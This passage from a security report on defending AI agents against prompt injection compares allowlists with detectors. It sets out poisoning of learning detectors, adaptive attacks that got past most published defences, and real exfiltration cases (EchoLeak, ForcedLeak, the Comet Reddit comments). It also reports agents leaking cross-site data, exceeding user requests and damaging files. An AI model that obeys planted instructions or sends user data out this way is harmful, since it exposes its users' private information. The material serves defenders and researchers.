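| 10% | 17 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 1% | 12 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The attack got past PAYL even when the detector was set so strictly that it flagged one normal packet in ten. The stricter setting only made the attack longer. Counting pairs of bytes made the profile much larger but gave little extra protection.

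### Teaching a detector that keeps learning

Normal activity changes, so some anomaly detectors update themselves with each new item they accept. An attacker can exploit this by sending harmless items that gradually shift what the detector treats as normal. Researchers call this poisoning.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much effort this takes against a simple detector. The detector stores n recent items as points, calculates their average c, and flags any new item farther than a distance r from c. When it accepts a new item x, it drops an old item xᵢ, and the average becomes:

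c′ = c + (x − xᵢ)/n

To get a hostile item accepted, the attacker first sends items that lie just inside the detector's boundary, on the side nearest the hostile item. Each one pulls the detector's average slightly toward the hostile item. The number of items needed grows exponentially with the distance the average has to move if the detector keeps all past items, but only linearly if it keeps a limited number.

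Kloft and Laskov tested this on real web traffic with 20 kinds of attack. An attacker who supplied all the new data never had to replace more than 35% of the original training items. An attacker who supplies only a share ν of the data faces a limit, because legitimate items keep pulling the average back. On average, the attacker can shift it by no more than:

ν/(1 − ν) × r

One of the attacks lay 0.179r outside the boundary. Solving ν/(1 − ν) = 0.179 gives ν = 15.2%, so the attacker would need to supply about that share of the traffic. In a simulation, this attack succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The required share for the 20 attacks ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%.

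Operators can also notice poisoning, because the detector flags more harmless items as its average moves away from normal traffic. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data until the operator has measured the false-positive rate, and switching off learning if the rate exceeds a limit. A limit of 0.5% seemed reasonable for a detector that normally flagged 0.1% of harmless items. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested poisoning on a different kind of network detector and developed a defence against it.

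Most prompt-injection detectors don't learn while in use, so an outsider can't retrain them by email. A gate that learned from a company's incoming mail would be exposed to this attack. Suppose the office agent's gate learns from the 1,000 items a day that outsiders can influence. If the figures for web traffic carried over, an attacker would have to add about 60 to 180 items a day to retrain it. That many items would be conspicuous if they came from one address, but less so if they were spread across fifty.

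### Injections that resemble office mail

Attacks on agents have also moved towards imitation. In its March 2026 article, OpenAI says early injections could be as simple as adding direct instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia page. Newer models are less likely to obey such instructions, and OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people.

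OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up to a meeting and said the assistant had permission to do what the email asked. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails thoroughly. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials.

That is why OpenAI compares the filter's job to detecting a lie. This email was worded ordinarily but made a false claim of permission, so a filter would need to know what the user had authorised to recognise it as hostile. The article doesn't report a test of any filter, but a contest run by Microsoft and others supports its view. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants attacked an email assistant. Text classifiers caught only 60–68% of the first-phase attacks that had made the assistant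 call its email tool, and many of these attacks read like ordinary work email.

An attacker may not need an instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that a detector looking for text that takes control of a model won't flag text that only makes a false claim. But such claims don't always work. The paper cites an experiment in which planted comments saying that some code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

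### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. It covers 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, usually against fixed or weak attacks. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For example, the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96% on AgentDojo.

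Four of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested were stand-alone detectors. They used a language model to propose variations of an attack, and gave it the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. An attack succeeded if it got past the detector and made the agent carry out the attacker's task. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% succeeded against PIGuard. PIGuard may have done better partly because it flags so much. At its default setting, it wrongly flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results in Liu's comparison.

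In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These figures come from tests with a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

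Another kind of detector relies on a language model's tendency to follow instructions. It gives a model a simple task with a known answer, together with the suspect text. A wrong answer suggests that the model followed an instruction in the text. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan et al., 2025) describes an adaptive attack that reduced detection to as little as 1.5% and made the protected model follow the planted instruction up to 88% of the time. The attack required no access to the model's internals and no automated search. The weakness is structural, because the suspect text can influence the answer that the detector checks.

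### Does the effort deter attackers?

A detector that attackers can beat may still make attacks harder, and in theory considerably harder. Fogla and Lee (2006) proved that finding the best possible blending attack is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But an attacker needs only a disguise that is good enough, and Fogla and Lee also showed that standard solvers can find near-optimal ones.

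In the main phase of the email contest, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams tried about 371,000 times to make an assistant send an unauthorised email. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which stages each attempt had passed. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded completely. The last column below covers GPT-4o-mini on a harder task, in which the email also had to include a confidential figure.

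| Defence | Average attempts before a team's first success | Teams that eventually succeeded at the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 60% |
| TaskTracker, which reads a model's internal state | 159 | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 506 | 32% |
| All defences combined | – | 17% |

The averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and they vary enormously from team to team. Even so, attackers clearly had to work harder against a better detector. Whether 506 attempts would deter an attacker depends on how they are made. A program can easily make that many against a private copy of the system, but 506 strange emails to the same company would probably attract attention.

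AI is also reducing the human work needed for attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes and their best attempts. They tested it on 100 simulated tasks, in which it had to make a model call an unrelated and usually harmless tool. Fixed attacks no longer worked well on leading models, and human attacks had nearly stopped working well on recent Gemini models. The swarm still succeeded, and every target was less resistant when the attacking model was more capable. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's external filters, so the result concerns the models themselves. A similar swarm could presumably use a detector's verdict to help score its attempts.

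### Can secrecy deny attackers practice?

An attacker who can't copy the detector has to test attacks on the real one. Fogla and colleagues proposed a version of PAYL that counts pairs of bytes separated by a randomly chosen gap. An attacker would have to guess the gap, or several gaps if the defender combined several models. Their early results were promising, but they left a full analysis for later and noted that each extra model requires more computation.

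For agents, the best evidence concerns MELON, one of the 12 defences. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a different one, and raises an alarm if both runs make any of the same tool calls. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one who knew exactly how it worked, so secrecy helped but didn't stop most attacks.

Attacks developed against one system can also work on another. Abdelnabi and colleagues took attacks that participants had developed against GPT-4o-mini and a small Microsoft model, and replayed them unchanged on models outside the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and about 23% of the time against GPT-5. This test didn't involve a detector, so it doesn't show how well attacks carry over between detectors.

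Secrecy probably helps most when the detector gives no feedback. Nasr and colleagues' search received a confidence score after every attempt. An attacker who emails a real company may get no reply and be unable to tell whether the detector blocked the message or the agent ignored it. A company that returns a detailed rejection notice loses this advantage.

### Does a disguise weaken the attack?

Text that looks harmless enough to pass the detector may also be too mild to influence the agent. Shire and Kim count an attack on their benchmark as successful once it gets past the detector, so their results don't measure this trade-off.

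The email contest provides some evidence that disguising an attack weakens it. Of about 183,000 attempts that a detector caught, 34,000 (19%) made the assistant call its email tool. Of the 180,000 that escaped detection, 7,200 (4%) did. However, some of the undetected emails may have been poor attempts with little in them to detect.

Wagner and Soto also had to give up the interactive session to disguise their attack, but they still found another way to do serious harm. The success rates of over 90% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues suggest that a determined attacker can usually evade detection and still do harm. The trade-off between disguise and capability reduces the share of attempts that succeed, which matters most if the attacker can make only a few.

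### Retraining and combining detectors

Defenders can adapt too. After the contest's main phase, the organisers updated the text classifier, used newer models for TaskTracker, revised the judge's instructions and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. They ran a second phase in March and April 2025, then replayed the attacks from both phases that had made the assistant call its email tool.

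| Detector | Caught, first-phase attacks | Caught, second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original text classifier | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Updated text classifier | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with an older model (Phi-3) | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with a newer model (Phi-4) | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Updating the text classifier helped by six or seven percentage points, but attackers gained far more than that between the phases. TaskTracker improved on the newer attacks, so adaptation doesn't always favour the attacker. The judge's 99.4% may overstate how well it resists attacks aimed at it, because many of the replayed attacks had been aimed at other defences. Almost a third of the teams that tried to beat the judge at the harder task succeeded. None of the detectors raised a false alarm on the organisers' harmless synthetic emails, but the calibration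 set contained only 300 of these, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of about 1%.

Nobody beat the full combination of defences with GPT-4o-mini in the contest's second phase. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, report that their attacks got past several detectors used together. The difference may come from computing power and feedback, since contestants saw neither confidence scores nor the assistant's replies. The organisers also changed so many things at once that they can't tell which change stopped the attacks.

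Nasr and colleagues doubt that retraining on a set of known attacks gives lasting protection. In image recognition, training on attacks worked only when developers generated new ones against the model throughout training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

Few developers seem to have tested their detectors this hard. *PromptShield* (2025) tested two handwritten ways of telling its detector that a text was harmless. It reports attack success rates of 0.0% and 11.4% on 200 injections, but neither attack was revised after failed attempts. Among 2026 systems, the probes that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 5 were tested against an automated attacker, but the attacker was not tuned to the probes.

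## How attackers get in through allowed sources

An allowlist admits an item based on its source or form, regardless of what the item says. An attacker who can write to any listed source therefore doesn't need to disguise the attack, and the list is only as safe as the least trustworthy person with that access. In the notation used for mimicry, A is now everything that anyone can deliver under a listed name, and M is the set of texts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. An attack exists if any text belongs to both sets.

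Researchers have documented four ways to exploit an allowlist. Strangers can post on permitted sites, a permitted address can redirect elsewhere, a listed domain can change owners, and a permitted service can pass data to an outsider. Several of the cases below involve lists that control what a page may load or where data may go, rather than what an agent may read, but their entries name sources in the same way and fail for the same reasons.

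### Strangers on permitted sites

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop's web page that contains the shop's product description, a customer's review and the user's saved card number, all under one origin. Only the shop knows who supplied each piece of text, and if a gate blocks the origin, the agent can't shop there.

In 2025 the security team at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated an attack through Reddit comments on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Zverev and colleagues report that instructions in the comments made the agent leak data from accounts the user was logged in to. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the user only had to ask for a summary of the page, and Comet could then fetch a one-time password from the user's email. An allowlist would have prevented this only by excluding Reddit or the mailbox, and people want agents to read both.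 Parker writes that Google prioritizes advertisements and user-written content on social media in its automated attacks on Chrome's agent.

Text from strangers can also reach sources that look internal. Many companies have an enquiry form on their website that saves each answer in the customer database. If the allowlist includes the database, it admits whatever a stranger typed into the form. Similarly, in the calendar example, an allowlist of colleagues' email addresses blocks the outsider's invitation, but if a colleague forwards the invitation to ask about it, the same text arrives from a permitted sender.

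Broad allowlist entries make attacks through allowed sources more likely. Salesforce's assistant removes web addresses by default, and *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to add their outside data sources as trusted addresses. Its example is all of docs.google.com, where anyone with a Google account can write a document.

### Addresses that forward elsewhere

Websites have used allowlists on a very large scale through Content Security Policy, or CSP. A site sends the policy with each page, listing the sources from which the browser may load scripts, images and other material. Its main purpose is to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a flaw in a website to insert a script into its pages. The browser would otherwise run that script as if the site's developers had written it, but under the policy it should refuse any script from a host that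 is not on the list.

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) describes how forwarding weakens the allowlists that browsers enforce. A developer who only partly trusts a host can permit a single file or folder on it. But many websites forward visitors to other pages, and for privacy reasons browsers check only the host once a request has been forwarded. If any permitted host forwards visitors to any address, an attacker can use it to load other files from the partly trusted host, as if the developer had permitted the whole host.

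OpenAI warned that if an agent's allowlist check covers only the first address, a trusted site can redirect the agent to an attacker's page. The check can prevent this by examining the full address again after every redirect.

### Entries that go stale

An entry can also become unsafe without anyone editing the list. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces a report by the security company Noma on a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Noma's researchers put instructions in an enquiry form, which saved them in the customer database. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent collected customers' email addresses and added them to an image's URL. Loading the image would send the email addresses to whoever ran the image's host.

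Salesforce's CSP should have blocked the image, because it permitted images from only 22 outside domains and groups of domains. But one of those domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that an attack would have had a good chance of going undetected, because the data would have gone to a domain that Salesforce trusted.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and published it on September 25. By then Salesforce had recovered the domain. It had also started enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output (The Hacker News, 2025). The fix was a stricter allowlist, which someone also has to maintain. Recovering the domain alone would not have been enough, because the old list also permitted every address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon's cloud customers can host their own files.

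Saltzer and Schroeder expected mistakes in a permission list to cause complaints. A lapsed domain that nobody uses causes none, so unneeded entries are the most likely to go stale unnoticed. The consequences would be just as serious for a list of sources that an agent may read, because whoever bought the domain could write anything on it and the gate would admit it.

### Services that carry data out

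In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how an outsider could steal data by sending a single email. The email's instructions for Copilot were worded as an ordinary request to the human recipient, and Microsoft's attack classifier missed them. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer, and the recipient's software loaded the image automatically, so the recipient never had to click on anything.

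As with ForcedLeak, a CSP blocked images from unknown domains, but its allowlist included a Microsoft Teams domain. A service on that domain would fetch other web addresses on request. The image's address pointed to this service, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

Willison (2025) describes the weakness in the Teams domain as an open redirect, an address that forwards visitors anywhere, whereas Reddy and Gujral describe a service that fetched the page itself. These weaknesses need different repairs. If the address forwards the user's browser, the browser can check the new destination against the list. But when the service fetches the page, the browser contacts only Microsoft and has no second address to check, so either the list has to exclude the service or the software has to keep confidential data out of the request.

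Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral write that the fixes reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. This option applies default-deny to incoming text, so it also makes Copilot ignore genuine information from outsiders.

In both cases, OpenAI's public-address rule would probably have stopped the leak, because an address that contains freshly stolen data is unlikely to be in a crawler's index.

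### A measurement of 26,011 allowlists

ForcedLeak and EchoLeak don't show how often allowlists fail, because they are single cases and security researchers publish the lists that fail. Weichselbaum and colleagues measured how often the allowlists in Content Security Policies (CSPs) fail, using a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. They found CSPs on 1,680,867 hosts and, after removing duplicates, had 26,011 distinct policies. They then checked automatically whether an attacker who could insert text into a page could run a script despite the policy.

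| Policies | Number | Run any script written into the page | List a host with a known weakness | Fail at least one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 84.38% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced, with rules on scripts | 22,425 | 87.63% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Enforced, without the most obvious mistakes | 2,437 | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

The 94.72% figure overstates how often allowlisting itself fails. Most of the policies that failed had a setting that lets the browser run any script written directly into the page, which defeats the purpose of a list. Developers often use this setting because removing it means rewriting large parts of a site. The last row is a better test because it leaves out policies with that setting and those that permit scripts from any host. About half of the remaining policies still failed, mostly because of a host on the list.

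The listed hosts were usually reputable. Of the 15 that appeared most often, many of them Google's, 12 let an attacker bypass the policy completely, and two more did so in combination with another common setting. Some returned data as a script and let the requester choose part of it. Others hosted a popular programming library that treats text on a page as code. These features are dangerous only when another site's allowlist permits the host, so the hosts' owners had no reason to remove them and may not know that the list exists.

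Longer lists were much less safe. Very short lists did fairly well, but 94.8% of policies with 12 hosts, the median number, were bypassable. A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. If each host independently has a probability p of being unsafe, a list of n hosts contains at least one unsafe host with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each host on a list of 12 has about a 22% chance of being unsafe, and the hosts are independent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 94.8%. For a list of three such hosts, it is 52%. A long list can therefore fail even if most of its entries are sound. Real hosts are not independent, though, because many sites list the same popular ones.

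The results don't directly give a failure rate for agents. A browser always runs a permitted script, whereas a model may ignore a planted instruction. But bypassing a CSP requires a particular technical feature on a listed host, while planting text for an agent may require only a comment box.

### One-time tokens for scripts

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that developers of complex sites can't keep such lists secure, and proposed approving individual scripts instead of hosts. Each time the server sends a page, it generates an unpredictable token called a nonce. It puts the token in the policy and on every script the developers placed in the page. The browser runs only scripts with the matching token, which an attacker can't guess.

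Approved scripts often load further scripts that don't have the token. The researchers therefore proposed a setting called "strict-dynamic", which extends a script's approval to any scripts it loads. The method still fails if an attacker's text ends up inside an approved script or determines the address from which an approved script loads another.

Google tried an allowlist and then tokens alone on Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. The allowlist needed five major changes in 2015 and grew to 15 long entries, at least one of which was still unsafe. After the switch, the developers had made no further changes by the time the study appeared.

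*Client-Side Security Reporting*, by Report URI, which sells CSP monitoring, says that cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's bug bounty payments in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, and credits Google's adoption of CSP. Other defences may have contributed, and the share also depends on how much Google paid for other kinds of bug.

Most websites have not followed. The Web Almanac's *Security* chapter for 2025 found a CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier, but mainly for other purposes, such as requiring encrypted connections. Among policies with rules on scripts, 92% included the setting that permits any script written into the page, about 20% used tokens and about 10% used "strict-dynamic". Browsers can ignore that setting when a policy also has a token, so fewer than 92% of these policies have the weakness, but the share is still at least roughly 70%.

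Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* covers 170,057 policies from a June 2026 crawl of popular sites. Of these, 46.8% had the permissive setting, 24.7% used tokens and 1.6% used "strict-dynamic". These percentages include policies without any rules on scripts, so they aren't comparable with the Almanac's. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, now counts a policy as reasonable in its *Web Mitigation Metrics* only if the policy uses tokens or hashes instead of a list of hosts.

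For an agent, the equivalent of a token would be a mark on each passage that the site's owner wrote. A website's developers write both the policy and the scripts, so they can add tokens themselves. Marks are harder to arrange because an agent's user doesn't control the pages the agent reads, so every site would have to add its own.

### One agent reading many sites

An allowlist permits each source separately, but some attacks depend on a combination of sources. Browsers guard against this with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading data on another. If a user has a bank's page and a hostile page open in two tabs, the hostile page can't read the balance. But an agent can read both pages into one context and then type on either.

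Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in AI agents. In their main attack, a hostile page contains a form and a frame showing another site, such as a bank. A planted instruction tells the agent to include the frame's contents in its summary of the page and enter that summary in the form. The attack requires the bank's site to allow other sites to display it in a frame. It worked in full against ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also gave their agents the access the attack needs, but the researchers did not complete it on those three. In the reverse version, an advertisement in a frame steals data from the page around it.

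Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and were safer, but their agents could do less. The tests ran in January and February 2026, so the products may have changed since.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak private information to attackers. In each test, an agent first handled private information on one simulated site, such as a bank or an airline, and then visited another where an attacker had planted instructions. A leak counted only if the agent wrote out exactly the information the attacker wanted.

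ChatGPT Atlas leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs. The leak rate for BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, depended on the site. When the instructions were in a Reddit post or comment, handwritten attacks succeeded 3–42% of the time, depending on the kind of private information, and attacks refined by a second model succeeded 31–73% of the time. On a Google form that the attacker owned, handwritten attacks succeeded every time for nine of the ten kinds of information. BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked for a written summary of the whole page, BrowserOS copied private data from the frame in every run.

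An allowlist that included both sites would not have stopped these leaks. An agent that can read and write on ten sites has 90 routes for moving data from one to another (10 × 9), and a simple allowlist permits them all. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets leave fewer routes because the sites are chosen for each task. Wang and colleagues instead built SOPGuard, which labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different one. SOPGuard eliminated the leaks on their benchmark and slowed the agent by 2–6%.

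SOPGuard doesn't restrict anything that happens within one origin. A review on a shopping site could still make the agent buy something from that shop or post the user's address in a public comment there.

### What each repair closes

Zverev and colleagues tried to close this gap with SPIDES, a system that uses labels on parts of a page. The user lists trusted sites, and the operators of those sites mark which elements contain other people's text and which sites may read private data. SPIDES hides text marked as untrusted unless the agent chooses to read it. If the agent does, SPIDES requires the user's approval for later actions that could have serious effects.

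One experiment compared SPIDES with other defences on 28 simulated websites, using 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. It assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model has read untrusted text. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. Against the typed extraction described in *Untrusted Content Masking*, 4.6–6.8% succeeded, and these supplied false values instead of instructions. None succeeded against SPIDES, which completed 67.1–86.1% of the harmless tasks. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, and the experiment assumed that the user always recognised an unsafe request.

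SPIDES's result of zero depends on correct labels. SPIDES treats any unmarked text on a trusted site as trusted, so the rule within each listed site is default-permit. A shop that forgets to mark its reviews exposes the agent to all of them. A stale allowlist entry is even worse, because the buyer of a lapsed domain could mark hostile text as trusted and SPIDES would accept the label.

The table compares labels with three other repairs.

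| Repair | Strangers' text on a permitted site | Forwarding | Stale entries | Services that carry data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer entries, such as exact pages | Excludes other pages, but not new comments on a listed page | Works if the gate checks every address in the chain | Still admits a listed page after its domain is sold | Can exclude the risky service while permitting the rest of the domain |
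| Expiry dates | No effect | No effect | Limits how long a stale entry lasts | No effect |
| Provenance labels | Works if the site labels strangers' text correctly | Works if the label records the final source | Fails if the new owner writes the labels | Can block private data, unless the service is an approved reader |
| Typed extraction | Blocks instructions but admits false values | Same | Same | Blocks the planted instruction, but doesn't check where data goes |

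Expiry dates are the easiest of these to add, but they help only if someone checks who owns the domain before renewing the entry. If an administrator checks every 90 days and a domain is equally likely to change hands on any day, a new owner will have an average of 45 days before the next check. Noma needed only one lapsed domain, so an administrator with a long list would need to check it often or shorten it.

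Finer entries and labels also take more work to maintain. Zverev and colleagues compare their labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for disabled users, and argue that most operators could manage the work. But tokens have spread slowly in CSP, which suggests that many operators would not do it, at least until a web platform added the labels by default.

### False statements from a permitted source

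These repairs deal with where text came from, what it may contain or what it may influence, but none of them checks whether it is true. Suppose a regular client's mailbox is on the company's allowlist, and someone with access to it falsely writes that Thursday's meeting has moved to another building. The sender matches a current entry, the message is labelled "trusted", and the new location passes typed extraction because it is a valid address. The assistant updates the calendar as it should, and the staff go to the wrong place.

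A false statement about money could do more harm. If a supplier's page gives a new account number for payments, an agent that trusts the page may pay a thief. Asking the user for approval helps only if the user knows the right account number, and the most obvious place to look it up is the changed page. The user's company would need to compare the account number with an earlier invoice or call the supplier on a phone number it already had.

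## What wrong refusals cost, and when each rule is cheaper

Allowlists and detectors both block some harmless content, which causes failed tasks, extra prompts and lost time for users. Which one does less harm overall depends on how these losses compare with the damage from the attacks each one lets in.

### How refusals add up over a task

An agent usually reads several items for one task, and losing any of them may spoil the result. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses a share f of harmless items and a task needs k items. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks that lose at least one item is:

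1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

When f is 1%, this gives the 9.6% calculated earlier for the office agent's ten-item tasks, but 63% for a 100-item task. To spoil at most a tenth of 100-item tasks, a gate could refuse only about one harmless item in 1,000.

The formula can be checked against the data in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, because Liu also counted the tasks in which a detector flagged at least one harmless tool result. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 tool results each, and τ-bench's have about 2.3.

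| Detector and benchmark | Harmless results flagged | Tasks hit, by the formula | Tasks hit, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |

The formula is close for the first two rows. It is too high for the rest, mainly because false alarms cluster in the same tasks. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 raised 102 false alarms in 67 tasks, while Prompt Guard 1 raised 108 in only 52. If a detector reacts to the format of one tool's output, a task that calls that tool three times gets three alarms but fails only once. Tasks also differ in length, and a few long ones can account for many of the alarms.

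An allowlist's refusals probably cluster even more, because omitting a client from the list blocks everything that client sends. Clustered refusals disrupt fewer tasks than the same number of independent refusals would, but the losses fall on the same few people. The employee who looks after the omitted client could find the agent useless.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Some false alarms come from single words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call this over-defense and measure it with a test set named NotInject. They found words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore", and had a language model write harmless sentences around them. The set has 113 sentences with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

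Meta's first Prompt Guard let through less than 1% of these sentences, and ProtectAI v2 let through 57%. LakeraGuard, a commercial product, let through 88% but caught only 53% of the attacks in two other test sets. Llama Guard 3, a general filter for harmful content, let through nearly all the sentences and caught 28% of the attacks. A good score on NotInject may mean only that a detector rarely flags anything.

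Li and Liu reduced the problem in their own detector. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless examples containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64% to 87%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before. But this detector, now called PIGuard, is the one that did so badly on AgentDojo's harmless tool results. The retraining made it less sensitive to certain words but did not prepare it for text in an unfamiliar format.

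Newer filters do better on the same sentences, though the ones tested in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) are again general safety filters. Two flagged none of the sentences. Another, Granite, flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

Changing a detector's threshold may not help either. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three kinds of detector, and no threshold kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest false-positive rates they could reach averaged between 23% and 28%.

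### People who approve everything

A gate can refer a doubtful item to a person instead of refusing it. This works only while the person is attentive, and measurements from agents support the old worry that people stop reading alarms and prompts.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of these requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they read some kinds of request more closely than others.

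An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, the drop within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

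People also write very broad allowlists to avoid approval prompts. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules let any Python or Node program run, which in practice allows almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval.

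Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, so the number of prompts alone can't explain the higher approval rate.

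Fewer prompts might still help if the remaining ones concern important actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports an average of 0.75 approval prompts per harmless AgentDojo task. At that rate, the office agent's 1,000 daily tasks would produce 750 prompts, or 15 for each of 50 employees.

All these figures concern actions. A prompt about whether to admit an email is probably harder to answer well, because the user may not have read the email and wants the agent to read it. Under either rule, it therefore seems unwise to rely on a person to catch bad content that the gate can't classify confidently.

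### The break-even point

Once people's approval is set aside, the two rules can be compared on what they refuse and what they let in. The comparison uses these quantities:

- p is the base rate.
- f is the detector's false-positive rate, assuming that it refuses whatever it flags.
- d is its detection rate.
- u is the share of harmless items the allowlist refuses.
- q is the share of hostile items that arrive through permitted sources.
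- R is the average cost of refusing a harmless item.
- M is the average cost of admitting a hostile one.

The expected cost per item is then:

detector: p(1 − d)M + (1 − p)fR

allowlist: pqM + (1 − p)uR

If the list refuses more harmless items than the detector (u > f) but admits fewer hostile ones (q < 1 − d), the list is cheaper when:

M/R > (1 − p)(u − f) / (p(1 − d − q))

For the office agent, one item in 10,000 is an attack (p = 0.0001). The best detector in Liu's comparison caught 82.2% of attacks (d) and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate items (f). Nobody has published the allowlist's two error rates, u and q, for a real agent, so suppose both are 5%. The allowlist and the detector then break even when a missed attack does about 3,100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal (M/R).

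The detector refuses about 100 harmless items a day and admits 0.178 hostile ones, while the list refuses 500 and admits 0.05. Choosing the list therefore means 400 more wrong refusals a day and 0.128 fewer misses, or about 3,100 wrong refusals for each miss prevented. If a wrong refusal wastes a dollar of someone's time, the list is worth choosing only if an average miss costs more than about $3,100.

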